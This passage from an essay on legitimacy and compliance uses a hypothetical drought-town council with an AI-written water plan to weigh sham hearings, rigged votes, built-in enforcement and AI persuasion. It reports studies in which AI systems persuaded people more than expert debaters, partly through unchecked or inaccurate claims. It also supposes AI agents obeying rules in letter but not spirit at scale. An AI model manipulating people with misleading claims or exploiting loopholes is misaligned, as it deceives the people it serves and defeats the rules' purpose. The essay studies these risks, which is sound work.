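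The experiment measured only whether people said they would comply, not whether they did, since nobody had to live on a different wage or change how they hired people. Their answers depended on the wording of the question. The display seemed to make people more willing to say they would abide by these particular decisions. But when they were asked whether they would still follow decisions they disagreed with, which is the question closest to the gardener's situation, the display made almost no difference (0.14 points on a seven-point scale, which could easily be due to chance).

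In the drought town, the council could play residents a recording of a neighbour whose well has run dry. Only a few people would need to speak, and the gardener might see the limit as reasonable after hearing them. But this wouldn't give her any part in the decision, and the council could do it just as easily for a plan an AI system had written. The council would also have to choose which neighbours she heard. In the experiment, the researchers selected the people they showed so that most of them seemed to support the invented result.

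## Can acceptance be produced without real participation?

Someone who values participation only because it makes people accept decisions should be equally satisfied with anything else that does so, and should prefer it if it costs less. If a recording of a neighbour's dry well gets the gardener to turn off her sprinklers, the acceptance argument gives the council no reason to hold a vote as well.

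Engineered acceptance is acceptance produced by persuasion, staging or deception instead of real participation. The council could hold a hearing after privately deciding to ignore whatever people say, use an AI system to persuade residents to agree, or hold a referendum on the AI system's plan and rig the result.

In the break-even model, none of these would have to work very well. The AI system's plan was only slightly behind the residents' plan, so a free trick that raised compliance by 3 points would put it ahead.

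### Hearings that can't change anything

People tend to think a procedure is fairer when they get to speak, even if they speak too late to affect the decision. The social psychologist Ronald Cohen pointed out in 1985 that companies could exploit this. Employers and employees often have conflicting interests, he argued, so a firm might offer its staff limited participation as a "strategic device to induce loyalty and commitment".

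MacCoun (2005), in *Voice, Control, and Belonging*, quotes Cohen and extends the worry to courts and governments, which can use courtesy and a chance to speak as an inexpensive way to distract people from unfair outcomes. He compares this to the way con artists, as described by the sociologist Erving Goffman, help a victim accept his loss so that he doesn't call the police.

One of MacCoun's collaborators watched a judge do something similar. The lawyers in an injury case had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff's lawyer warned that she might refuse it because she wanted a court to hear her. So the judge put on his robe and staged a hearing in a courtroom with no audience, where he let her tell her story from the witness stand. Afterwards she accepted the settlement. Telling her story had no effect on the terms, which may have been perfectly fair, but it seems to have won her agreement.

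Some evidence suggests that feeling fairly treated affects people's choices as well as their opinions. MacCoun describes a study of lawsuits in US federal courts, in which an arbitrator proposed an award and either side could reject it and go to trial. Acceptance was more closely linked to how fair people thought the hearing was than to the size of the award (0.47 against 0.20, where 0 means no link). However, the study was correlational, and because the hearings were real, it doesn't show whether people would be as accepting without real participation.

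Fair treatment seems much less closely linked to obeying the law than to accepting decisions. MacCoun reports a survey of Californians in which fair treatment predicted whether people accepted the decisions of police and courts (0.32) but hardly predicted whether they complied (0.06). A sham hearing might therefore stop the gardener from complaining without getting her to turn off her sprinklers. The council might settle for that, since complaints ended automated enforcement in Fresno.

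Hearings can also cause delays. In the 1980s, New Jersey introduced quick arbitration hearings for small car-accident claims, hoping to clear a backlog of trials. Few of these cases would have gone to trial anyway, but people liked the chance to tell their side, so private settlements fell from 92% to 45% of cases, and cases took longer to finish.

### Talking people round

An AI system can speak to every resident at once, and recent evidence suggests that it would be more persuasive than anyone the council could hire. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people recruited online. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100 before and after discussing it by text with an AI system or a human. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes, and participants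 were not told which kind of partner they had. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI system.

| Persuader | Average shift towards the policy, compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
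| AI systems | 12.9 points |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.

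The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive than the debaters because they said more. They averaged 294 words per reply, against 54 for the debaters, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human length and speed, they made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up. A council that used such a system could therefore win over residents without informing them.

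The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with a persuasive AI system, one of 18 professional canvassers, or an AI system that discussed something else. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for that charity. The persuasive AI system raised the average donation by about 21p, and the canvassers raised it by about 7p.

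Most of the persuasion wore off. In September 2026, the researchers got new ratings from 2,782 participants in the first three experiments, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, and the remaining 0.4 could easily be due to chance. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

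None of the experiments tested whether people obeyed a rule, and Hackenburg and colleagues list compliance with public-health policy among the open questions. Giving away part of a bonus takes one click just after the conversation, whereas the gardener would have to sit through a 14-minute chat without being paid and then keep to a watering limit all summer.

Suppose that every four points of extra agreement produced one point of extra compliance, a rate invented for illustration. Straight after the conversations, compliance with the AI system's plan would rise by about 3 points, just enough to exceed compliance with the residents' plan. Ten months later, the gain would be half a point. The council could repeat the conversations every month at little cost, but the experiments can't show whether repetition would sustain the effect or just annoy people.

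### When people notice

Having a say can also make people angrier. In the late 1970s, Folger and colleagues studied people who received unfair pay. Those who'd had a say were usually more content, but it could make them less content if they learned that someone else also thought the pay unfair. Researchers call this the frustration effect. One reason may be that speaking raises people's hopes, as Hildreth and colleagues found in their creativity contest. After the hearing, the gardener might hear from her neighbours that they all argued for a fourth watering night too, and feel more cheated than if the council had never asked.

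Lind and Tyler judged in 1988 that such backfiring was rare. But laboratory participants usually deal with an authority once, while employees deal with the same manager for years and can learn whether the manager sincerely wants their opinions. Management researchers use the term "pseudo voice" for asking people's views with no intention of considering them.

A survey of 137 employees at a Dutch healthcare organisation looked for the effects of pseudo voice. Employees who had more opportunity to give their views tended to speak up more, but this link was weaker among those who thought their manager ignored what they said. Those who spoke up less reported more conflict in their teams. The researchers think that pseudo voice causes silence and that silence causes conflict, but a single survey can't establish this, since conflict may also make people speak up less.

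Fourteen managers answered some of the same questions. They rated their own tendency to disregard employees' views at 2.50 on a seven-point scale, while employees rated it at 2.08. With so few managers the gap is uncertain, but it suggests that some managers had disregarded employees' views without the employees noticing. The researchers expect that pseudo voice could succeed in a one-off decision but would fail in repeated ones as employees caught on. A town that sets its watering rules every spring is making repeated decisions.

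### Votes that don't count

Falsified participation can also produce acceptance while nobody knows it is false. Fulay and colleagues tested a display that raised people's trust in a process where nobody's vote had counted.

Apffelstaedt and Freundt (2022), in *Corrupted Votes and Rule Compliance*, tested what happens when people do know. In each session, 100 participants competed for a £100 lottery prize. Half of them, chosen at random, would get ten tickets each and the rest would get none. Before learning which half they were in, participants decided whether, if they received tickets, they would give three, worth 60p on average, to someone with none.

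People first chose whether to share without any rule. Then they voted on a "code of conduct" that would ask everyone either to share or not to share, and chose again under each possible rule. Nobody punished them for ignoring the rule, so any compliance was voluntary.

In one session, the majority simply decided. In the other three, the experimenters interfered after people had voted and told them how:

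- They counted only the votes of people who paid 20p.
- They offered everyone 20p to switch their vote to the other rule.
- They counted only the votes of people with household incomes above £40,000.

A later group had no election, and a computer chose the rule at random, with even odds. The table shows the share of people who followed each rule.

| | No rule | Fair vote | Corrupted vote | Coin flip |
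|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule to share | 61% | 85% | 74% | 75% |
| Rule not to share | 39% | 70% | 69% | 70% |

After a fair vote, the rule to share cut the proportion of people who kept all their tickets from 39% to 15%. After a corrupted vote, the fall was about half as large, and people complied no more than they did when a computer had chosen the rule. All three kinds of corruption had similar effects. They mainly affected people who hadn't shared in the first round, who are the most important to win over. Their compliance dropped from 66% to about 43%.

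Corruption didn't reduce compliance with the rule against sharing. Apffelstaedt and Freundt attribute this to people's expectations of one another, which corruption didn't change. They had shown some participants a sample of earlier players in which four out of five had shared, and others a sample in which only two out of five had. The samples changed participants' expectations, and those who expected more people to follow the rule were more likely to follow it themselves. There was also no gain for corruption to undo, because a fair vote hadn't raised compliance with this rule above the coin-flip level.

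Expectations had no detectable effect on compliance with the rule to share. Compliance fell mostly among people whose own votes hadn't counted and people who thought the corruption had distorted the result. The corruption actually moved the vote shares by only 3 to 11 points and never changed which rule won. People seem to have objected to how the experimenters ran the election, even though a fair one would have produced the same rule.

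Another possible explanation is that a rule against sharing gives people an excuse to keep their tickets, and that excuse works equally well whoever provides it. Either way, the watering limit looks more like the rule to share, because it requires people to give something up. But if residents follow the limit mainly because they see their neighbours following it, a rigged referendum might do less damage than this comparison suggests.

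Each kind of corruption was tested on only 100 participants, and two of the three separate effects just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, though the combined effect was clear. The coin-flip group also took part more than a year after the others, so that comparison may partly reflect other differences between the groups.

### How good does the deception have to be?

When people in the corrupted-votes experiment knew about the corruption, compliance fell to about the level of an imposed rule, not below it. This is weaker support than one might expect for the obvious objection to engineered acceptance, that people will find out. If that were the worst that could happen, a council that would otherwise impose its plan would lose nothing by rigging a referendum first, except the cost of holding it.

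A real scandal would probably do more harm than the one in the experiment, because participants there learned of the corruption before they had obeyed anything and would never deal with the same authority again. Residents who discovered that they had let their gardens die because of a fake majority might stop believing the council about everything else. In the Belgian experiment, governments seemed to lose support even when they ignored a citizens' assembly openly.

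Suppose that, compared with an openly imposed rule, a rigged vote raises compliance by 10 points while the rigging stays secret and lowers it by 20 points once exposed. Rigging then raises compliance on average if the chance of exposure is below one in three. That chance grows with time. If the chance of exposure is 5% each year, it reaches 64% over 20 years. If better deception cuts the yearly chance to 0.5%, the 20-year chance is about 10%.

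An argument for honesty that relies on the risk of getting caught becomes weaker as deception improves. AI could improve deception, for example by inventing thousands of convincing responses to a consultation, but it could also help journalists spot the fakes. It is hard to say which side would gain more.

Persuasion doesn't need to be secret to work. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. The council could announce that an AI system would contact every household to argue for the plan, and the campaign might work just as well as a secret one.

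### Acceptance as a warning

Engineering acceptance can lead to worse outcomes even if nobody ever finds out. When residents judge plans for themselves, their refusal can warn the council that a plan is bad. A council that can get people to accept anything loses that warning, and more people go along with its mistakes.

Suppose nine in ten of the AI system's plans would do 100 units of good if everyone complied, and one in ten would do 100 units of harm, perhaps by draining the wells that poorer streets depend on. If residents make up their own minds, 75% follow a good plan and 20% follow a harmful one, for an average value of 0.9 × 75 − 0.1 × 20 = 65.5. If persuasion gets 80% of people to follow any plan, the average is 0.9 × 80 − 0.1 × 80 = 64, so engineered acceptance produces more compliance but does slightly less good.

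Someone who cares only about results can use this argument, but it has limits. It assumes that residents can recognise a harmful plan, which may be difficult when the harm is slow or technical. It also weakens as the AI system gets better. If only one plan in 20 were harmful, the averages would be about 70 and 72, and engineered acceptance would have the higher one. The council could also get some of the same warning by asking residents privately what they think before the persuasion starts, without letting them decide anything.

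### Would people keep the belief if they knew where it came from?

The philosopher Bernard Williams proposed a test that even an undetected deception would fail. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), he held that people's acceptance of a power does nothing to justify it if that power produced the acceptance. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), he suggested checking this by asking whether people would give up their belief if they properly understood how they had acquired it.

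Residents who obey the watering limit because they think a majority voted for it would lose that reason if they learned the council had made up the count. Those who trust the plan because they think the council listened to them would probably stop trusting it if they learned the council had printed the leaflets before hearing from them. Both beliefs fail the test even if no one learns the truth.

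Persuasion can pass this test. If the AI system showed the gardener accurate reservoir figures, she could learn how it had planned the conversation and still find the figures convincing. If it wore her down with 37 claims that she had no time to check, she might reconsider once she learned how it had persuaded her. So the test counts against some persuasion but doesn't require a vote or even a hearing, and a council could satisfy it by explaining its plan honestly.

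The test is harder to apply to beliefs that people grow up with. Nearly every government teaches children to respect it, so its power helps produce their belief in it. Williams recognised that it is hard to say which kinds of influence should count. Acceptance that comes from real participation might also have trouble passing the test. Suppose a resident helped write a plan and follows it mainly because people get attached to things they have worked on, as the builders of the IKEA boxes did. If she learned this, she might wonder whether the plan had ever deserved her loyalty, especially if the council had arranged the meetings to create that loyalty.

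Williams's test is about normative legitimacy, so it doesn't help someone who values participation only because it produces compliance. People keep their sprinklers off whether or not the belief that leads them to comply passes the test. Treating a failed test as a sign that the belief would collapse if the truth came out just repeats the objection about getting caught. Someone who objects to a deception that nobody will ever discover and that does no other harm has to think that it matters in itself whether people know the truth about how they are governed.

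### What if people no longer want anything else?

In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), the political theorist Steven Lukes distinguished three ways of exercising power over people. The most visible is to win an open dispute, as the council does when it outvotes the gardener's supporters. A less visible way is to keep an issue off the agenda, for example by never letting the council discuss a fourth watering night. The third is to shape what people want so that no grievance arises.

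An AI system that talked to the gardener every week for a year might bring her to prefer gravel and cactuses to tomatoes. It wouldn't have to lie to her. She would follow the watering limit without effort, and a survey would find her content with both the limit and the council. (Hackenburg and colleagues' results don't show that AI can do this, since most of its influence on opinions faded within months.)

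Lukes argued that power of this kind can harm people by leading them to want things that are against their real interests. One of his examples came from the political scientist Matthew Crenson's study of air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, where one company, U.S. Steel, dominated the economy, did not pass one until 1962. The company hardly had to argue against controls, because its reputation was enough to keep others from raising the issue. Lukes thought it safe to assume that people in Gary would rather not have been poisoned, whether or not they were complaining.

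In cases like Gary, the objection is based on outcomes and holds even if no one discovers anything. Dirty air damages people's lungs even when they have stopped minding it. If the council persuaded poorer residents to be content with water that made them ill, the break-even model would have to subtract the illness from the plan's value to account fully for the results.

It is harder to say what the gardener's real interests are. Lukes answered, roughly, that they are what she would choose if she were free of the power in question and able to decide for herself. But outside influences shape everyone's tastes, and she may have taken up tomatoes because of a seed company's advertising. Critics of Lukes also worry that anyone who claims to know people's real interests better than they do can use the claim to overrule them. An AI planner, for example, might overrule residents who voted for their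 own plan by insisting that they had mistaken what was good for them.

MacCoun suggests a way round part of this problem. Researchers can compare what people believe about a procedure with how it really works, without deciding what people ought to want. For example, they could ask residents how often hearings change the council's plans, then count how often they do. A large gap would suggest that the hearings were pacifying people under false pretences. But this comparison wouldn't detect any problem with the gardener's new tastes, because she could have an accurate picture of the council, the AI system and the conversations that changed her mind.

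If outcomes are judged by how far people get what they want, changing her wants has improved them, because she gets what she wants and the reservoir is fuller. Even if outcomes include her health and her enjoyment of life, she may be no worse off with cactuses. Someone who still objects has to say that she should have had more control over what she came to want. This objection rests on the value of agency, which data on sprinkler use can't support or refute.

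## Does enforcement built into code make voluntary compliance unnecessary?

A council that wanted neither to persuade nor to deceive the gardener could fit a remote-controlled valve to every irrigation pipe in town and close the valves on the forbidden nights. Her sprinklers would then stay off whatever she thought of the three-night limit, so the council would no longer need her acceptance, at least for that rule.

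### Punishing a breach or preventing it

Fresno's smart meters detected every violation, but a household could still water its lawn and pay the fine. A closed valve takes away that choice. It is an example of enforcement by design, which means building a system so that people can't break the rule.

The American law professor Lawrence Lessig (1998), in *The Laws of Cyberspace*, drew the same contrast for the internet. Law punishes people afterwards, so someone who doesn't pay his taxes may go to jail. The software and hardware of a network, which Lessig called code, work more like a wall, because most people can't choose whether to obey them. At the University of Chicago, anyone could plug a computer into a socket and use the internet anonymously, while Harvard's network accepted only registered machines and let the university trace what each one did. An administrator at each university had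 chosen these rules. Lessig worried that people would mistake such choices for facts of nature and never argue about them.

In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, the legal scholar Roger Brownsword (2019) uses the term "technological management" for technology that limits what people can do in practice. Cameras and sensors are a softer tool, because they make offenders more likely to be caught but leave the offence possible. After someone reported a drone near Gatwick airport in December 2018 and the airport closed for two days, the British government widened the zone where the law forbids drones. Others wanted to make it impossible to fly drones there.

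| Rule | Punishing a breach | Preventing it | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | A camera and a fine | A speed limiter in the car | Slowing down in fog |
| Income tax | Audits of what people declare | Employers withhold tax from wages | Declaring cash income |
| Watering limit | A meter and a fine | A valve on the irrigation pipe | Reporting a leak |

Tax withholding shows how much difference built-in enforcement can make. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans misreport about 1% of their wages, which employers report and withhold tax from, but about 55% of income that nobody else reports. The gap is probably too big to be explained by people who want to cheat choosing cash work. Withholding still relies on employers to hand over the money honestly, but there are far fewer employers than workers, and auditors can check them more easily.

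### The model when nobody can disobey

If valves make everyone comply, c is 1 for both plans in the break-even model. The residents' plan then delivers 90 × 1 − 5 = 85, and the AI system's plan delivers 100. Participation can't raise compliance any further, so its only effect is to lower the town's result by 15 points, 5 for the meetings and 10 for the lower-quality plan.

The valves cost money too. The residents' plan without valves was worth 62.5, so the AI system's plan with valves is better if the valves cost less than 37.5.

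A valve only controls sprinklers, however. Suppose that code can guarantee a share s of a plan's value, and that the rest depends on things people do voluntarily, at the old rates of 60% for the AI system's plan and 75% for the residents' plan. The two plans are then worth:

AI system's plan: 100 × (s + (1 − s) × 0.60) = 60 + 40s

Residents' plan: 90 × (s + (1 − s) × 0.75) − 5 = 62.5 + 22.5s

The two plans break even when s, the share of the value that code can guarantee, is one-seventh, or about 14%. Above that, the AI system's plan is better, even when people still have to supply nearly 86% of the value voluntarily.

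That figure is low because the residents' plan was only slightly ahead to begin with. If voting raised voluntary compliance to 90%, the AI system's plan would win only once code guaranteed just over half of the value.

### What a valve can't make people do

To enforce a rule completely, a machine has to detect the forbidden act and control something the act requires. A ticket barrier can do this for a train fare, and a bank's software can block a transfer larger than the account balance. It is hard to imagine a device that could completely enforce the duty to drive carefully or to look after a child.

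Even with the watering limit, valves only partly remove the need for voluntary compliance. The gardener could get around them by filling a watering can in her kitchen. Valves also can't make her report a burst main, or answer truthfully when the water department asks whether anyone in her house needs extra water for medical reasons. And if the council forgot about paddling pools when it wrote the plan, the valves won't stop people from filling them.

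Workplaces have many similar gaps. A hospital's software can stop a nurse from giving a drug until she has scanned the patient's wristband, but it can't make her notice that he looks worse than yesterday. Trade unions have long used these gaps in disputes with employers. In a "work to rule", staff follow every written instruction and do nothing else, and the service slows down even though nobody has disobeyed.

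Enforcement by design achieves little when most of a rule's value comes from people's honesty, care or initiative, and whether they accept the rule may then matter a good deal. Acceptance matters much less when most of the value comes from one physical or digital step that a machine can block. This is true of many rules about money, access and software, and of much of the water plan.

### Does control use up goodwill?

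A resident who resents the valve on her pipe may stop reporting leaks, but the calculation with s was based on the assumption that valves don't affect behavior they can't control.

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested whether people give less when they are forced to give a minimum. One player, the agent, had 120 units and could give any number of them to a second player, who received two units for each one given. Before the agent chose, the second player could impose a minimum gift or leave the agent free. When the minimum was 10 units, agents gave 17.5 on average if it was imposed and 23.0 if they were left free. When it was 5 units, the averages were 12.2 and 25.1. Many agents took the minimum as a sign of distrust and gave little more than it required.

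When the minimum was 20, the difference nearly vanished (25.4 against 26.7), because the higher minimum forced selfish players to give much more. Control did the most damage when the minimum was low. If the same is true of the town, valves might be worth some lost goodwill only if they save a lot of water.

Anthony Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated the two weaker versions with 476 people. They also found hidden costs, but these usually did not outweigh the gains from control. In another experiment, the hidden cost disappeared when the minimum applied to both players. A watering limit that applies to everyone, including the councillors, is closer to that version.

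In a field experiment with online workers, *Adverse effects of control?* (2024) found that introducing a control into an existing job reduced performance, mainly on challenging tasks. Performance on simple tasks didn't change. Most of the loss came from workers who had previously been motivated by more than money.

Friebel, Heinz and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Really Kneaded?*, studied a large German bakery chain that removed two checklists from half its shops, chosen at random. In a 2023 draft, Friebel and colleagues report that sales rose by 2 to 3%, far fewer shop managers left, and mystery shoppers found no increase in problems. The gains seem to have come from greater trust and commitment rather than from the time staff saved. But the chain had picked checklists that staff considered slow and of little use. It later abolished one they found demeaning and kept another that helped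 them coordinate production.

Fines can also increase the behaviour they penalise. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, counted how many parents collected their children late from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks, six of the centres, chosen at random, began to charge 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child when parents were more than ten minutes late. Late pick-ups at these centres rose from an average of 8 a week before the fine to about 16 while it was in force. After the centres dropped the fine, late pick-ups averaged nearly 19 a week over the last four weeks. The average hardly changed at the other four centres.

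One explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the favour into a service they could buy. Another is that parents hadn't known what would happen if they were late too often, and learned from the fine that the worst consequence was a small charge. The second explanation could hold even if parents felt as much goodwill as before. Either way, Gneezy and Rustichini expected that a very large fine would have reduced lateness.

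Later researchers used online surveys to present people with a similar day-care scenario and one about income tax. Respondents said they would break the rule less if there were a fine, and returned to their earlier answers once the fine ended. Survey answers are weaker evidence than the behaviour observed in Haifa, but the Haifa study covered only ten centres in one part of the city.

Nobody can pay to get past a valve as they can pay a fine, so the Haifa result doesn't show that valves would increase lawn watering. But valves could reduce voluntary compliance with the parts of the plan they don't control. Suppose code guarantees half of the plan's value. By the formulas above, the AI system's plan is worth 80 and the residents' plan 73.75. If residents resent valves that an AI system imposed but not valves they voted for, the AI system's plan would lose its lead if voluntary compliance with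 it fell from 60% to 47.5%. The experiments suggest that a fall of that size is possible but far from certain.

### Somebody has to run the code

Residents who can't disobey a valve may still be able to get rid of it. In the United States, new cars of the 1974 model year wouldn't start until the people in front had fastened their seat belts. Brownsword reports that the Department of Transportation estimated this would save 7,000 lives and prevent 340,000 injuries a year. Drivers hated it, many disconnected the device, and Congress scrapped the requirement within the year.

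Companies can also remove the enforcement they build into their products. DJI, the biggest maker of consumer drones, used to block its drones from taking off near airports. In January 2025 it replaced the block in the United States with a warning that pilots can dismiss, and said that responsibility lay with the pilots.

The collapse of an investment fund called the DAO is the best-known test of rules meant to work without anyone's agreement. The fund existed only as a program on the Ethereum network and held its money in ether, the network's currency. In spring 2016, about 11,000 people put roughly $150 million into it. Under the fund's terms, if the code and a human description of it conflicted, the code prevailed.

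On 17 June, an attacker exploited a mistake in the program, which paid out withdrawals before updating the account's balance. By requesting another withdrawal before each update, the attacker took about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker argued that this wasn't theft because the code allowed it.

Another rule in the program kept the attacker from spending the ether for about a month. Meanwhile, Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the network's software that would move the ether to where investors could reclaim it. But Ethereum ran on thousands of computers with different owners, and nobody could make those owners install it. In an informal vote weighted by how much ether people held, about 87% of the vote supported the change, though the voters held only about 5% of all ether.

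Most of the network switched to the new software on 20 July. A minority kept running the old software because they thought that reversing the transfer broke the promise that had made the system worth using. Their version, now called Ethereum Classic, still exists, and in its records the attacker kept the ether.

So even a rule that is enforced automatically depends on people who agree to run it, though they may not be the people it governs. The valves in the drought town need the cooperation of engineers, a software supplier and a majority of the council. The valves depend on residents' acceptance only to the extent that residents can put pressure on one of these parties, as drivers did with Congress.

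### Enforcement that can judge

In the past, code enforced only rules that a machine could apply without judgement. AI systems can read a complaint, listen to a phone call or spot a hose in a photograph, so a city could use them to cheaply monitor much of what a valve can't control. These systems could also make exceptions, for example by opening the gardener's valve when her shed is on fire.

But a system that takes circumstances into account has to find out what they are, often by asking. The gardener could report a fire that isn't there, or claim that her grandchildren depend on her tomatoes for food. The city would have to check her claims or rely on her honesty.

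Three recent reviews of automated workplace monitoring found that it increased stress but didn't consistently improve performance. In an experiment comparing automated control with control by a manager, people seemed to see the manager's control more negatively. Automated control didn't reduce performance, but it also didn't bring the improvements that human control could.

AI could change more by doing the work itself. If an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, monitored the pipes for leaks every night, the town would no longer need residents to report them. Less of the plan's value would depend on goodwill, so a vote would add less.

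If AI agents work without human oversight, the agents themselves have to follow the rules. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a founder who runs a company this way and notes that the agents' actions will either comply with the law or break it, whatever the agents' legal status. In 2025, Cullen O'Keefe and three other scholars proposed that developers build agents to refuse illegal acts, even when those acts would serve the person giving the orders. According to *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), they based the proposal on the law that governs human agents, who stay responsible for their own crimes. That responsibility helps stop employers from profiting by having someone else break the law for them.

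A law-following agent running the gardener's sprinklers would keep them off on Tuesdays however much she argued, and whether or not she had voted on the limit. The council would get the effect of a valve without installing one. But the gardener could buy an agent that followed the law less strictly, unless the law forbade it, and she could still water by hand with a hose.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that laws written for people may fit AI agents badly. An act that is harmless when one person does it can be harmful when AI systems do it faster or on a far larger scale. Under the three-night limit, for example, a household could legally fill a large tank on each permitted night and water from it all week. Few people would bother, but if thousands of agents worked out the same trick, the reservoir could run low even though every household obeyed the rule. *Legal Alignment*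 treats it as an open question how to get AI systems to follow the spirit of the law as well as the letter. A town that relied on agents would need either an answer to that question or much better rules.

### Rules that nobody can break

People often write rules expecting officials to enforce them loosely. A driver who goes slightly over the limit to overtake a tractor rarely gets a ticket, so a limiter set at the legal speed is stricter than the rule drivers are used to. Fresno weakened its watering rules after automated enforcement showed households how strict they were. The EU now requires speed assistance in all new cars, but it allows systems that only warn the driver, and drivers can override the system or switch it off.

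Automatic enforcement also makes mistakes more harmful. An inspector will ignore sprinklers running next to a burning shed, but a simple valve stays shut during the fire. Abiri argues that people governed by AI need an accessible way to challenge a decision, with an impartial review and a real remedy. A review after the shed has burned down is little use to its owner, so a town with valves would also need a way to open them at once.

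Preventing disobedience also removes a way to test whether a rule should exist. In 1960, four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and stayed after the staff refused to serve them. Thousands of people soon joined similar protests across the South, and the store began serving Black customers at the counter that summer. If the door had opened only for white customers, the students could still have marched outside, but they couldn't have shown others what the rule meant by calmly breaking it.

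Widespread disobedience can also show that a law has failed. Americans kept drinking under Prohibition, which helped persuade the country to repeal it in 1933.

For someone who cares only about results, the value of that warning depends on how much harm a bad plan does. In the earlier example, where one in ten of the AI system's plans does 100 units of harm, the average value was 65.5 when residents judged for themselves. With valves it rises to 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 100 = 80, even though the valves enforce the harmful plans too. People's freedom to refuse would be worth more than the valves only if a harmful plan did more than about 281 units of harm. That seems unlikely for lawn watering, but a rule about medicines or food supplies might do that much damage before anyone managed to change it.

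The council could keep part of the warning by putting an override button on every valve and publishing how often people press it. One press during a fire wouldn't mean much, but hundreds on the same hot day would suggest that something was wrong with the plan. The button would also let people break the rule, so the amount of water saved would again depend partly on whether they accepted the rule.

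## Does acceptance still matter once people can no longer resist?

Residents of the drought town who can't open a valve can still make trouble for the council that installed it. They can refuse to pay their water bills, block the road to the pumping station or vote the councillors out, and the engineers who maintain the valves can go on strike. These actions give them leverage, the power to make trouble for rulers by withholding work, taxes, obedience or peace. While residents have leverage, the council takes a risk by ignoring their views, even if the valves stop everyone from watering a lawn on the wrong night. That risk shrinks if AI systems maintain the valves and guard the pumping station.

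### Why rulers have needed people

The philosopher David Hume pointed out in 1741 that the governed always outnumber those who govern them. He wrote that a sultan might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but had to lead his own guards by their opinions. Weber similarly thought that a ruler normally needs his officials and soldiers to believe in his right to rule. He thought pay helps keep them loyal, but those who obey only for money may desert the ruler when his position weakens.

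The American political scientist Gene Sharp argued in *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) that this dependence extends to the whole population. A dictator can't collect taxes, run trains and guard prisons alone, so his power consists of other people's cooperation, which they can withdraw.

Sharp's theory works best when the ruler needs something from the people he mistreats. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung noted that some rulers don't. A government that wants a group's land but not its labour loses little if the group goes on strike. The group then has to win over people the government does need, such as its voters or soldiers.

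Margaret Levi, another American political scientist, comes closest to the acceptance argument. In *Of Rule and Revenue* (1988), she described taxpaying as "quasi-voluntary". The state punishes evaders it catches, but it can't afford to chase everybody, so it relies on people who pay because they think the government keeps its promises and other people are paying too. She later applied the idea of conditional consent to military service. During the First World War, for example, the Australian government twice asked voters to let it conscript men to fight overseas. Voters refused both times, and the government sent only volunteers.

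### How often withdrawing cooperation works

Erica Chenoweth's *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) examined campaigns since 1900 to overthrow a government or win a territory's independence. Among the 565 that had ended by 2019, about 51% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded within a year of their peak, compared with 26% of the violent ones. People may choose peaceful methods where they already have a better chance of winning, but Chenoweth reports that nonviolent campaigns still did better after allowing for the type of regime, its military strength and how harshly it responded.

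Nonviolent campaigns seem to win largely by getting the ruler's supporters to change sides. In Serbia in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on crowds demanding that President Slobodan Milošević step down. Some later said they thought they had seen a friend or a cousin among the protesters, according to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025).

The success rate of nonviolent campaigns peaked at 65% in the 1990s and has been below 34% since 2010. By 2022, Chenoweth judged it the lowest in more than a century. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab*, a Harvard web page, reports that about 90% of mass movements for democracy have failed since 2010. The two figures probably differ because they cover different movements or use different definitions of failure.

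In 2020, Chenoweth mainly blamed changes in the movements. At their peaks, campaigns in the 1990s involved 2.7% of the population on average, but those since 2010 have involved only 1.3%. Movements also relied more on marches, which social media makes easy to organise, and less on strikes. Unlike a march, which shows a government that people are angry, a strike takes away something it needs. When hospital workers in Hong Kong went on strike in February 2020 to have the border with mainland China closed, the government shut all but three of its checkpoints.

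Chenoweth has since put more emphasis on governments. In remarks published in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Can Support Democracy Movements*, Chenoweth noted that armed rebellions are failing more often too, which suggests that governments have become better at defeating opponents of every kind. Harvard Magazine reports that fewer soldiers and police now change sides. Governments train them to resist appeals from protesters, dismiss those whose loyalty they doubt, or bring in outsiders, as Bahrain did in 2011 with troops from Saudi Arabia. Bahrain's uprising failed even though it had mobilised more than 3.5% of the population, a level at which earlier movements had almost always won.

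People still have some leverage. *Nonviolent Action Against Democratic Erosion* (Cebul, 2025) lists Guatemala, Slovakia and South Korea among the countries where peaceful campaigns delayed or reversed democratic decline, though similar campaigns failed in El Salvador, Nicaragua and Venezuela.

### How AI could end the dependence

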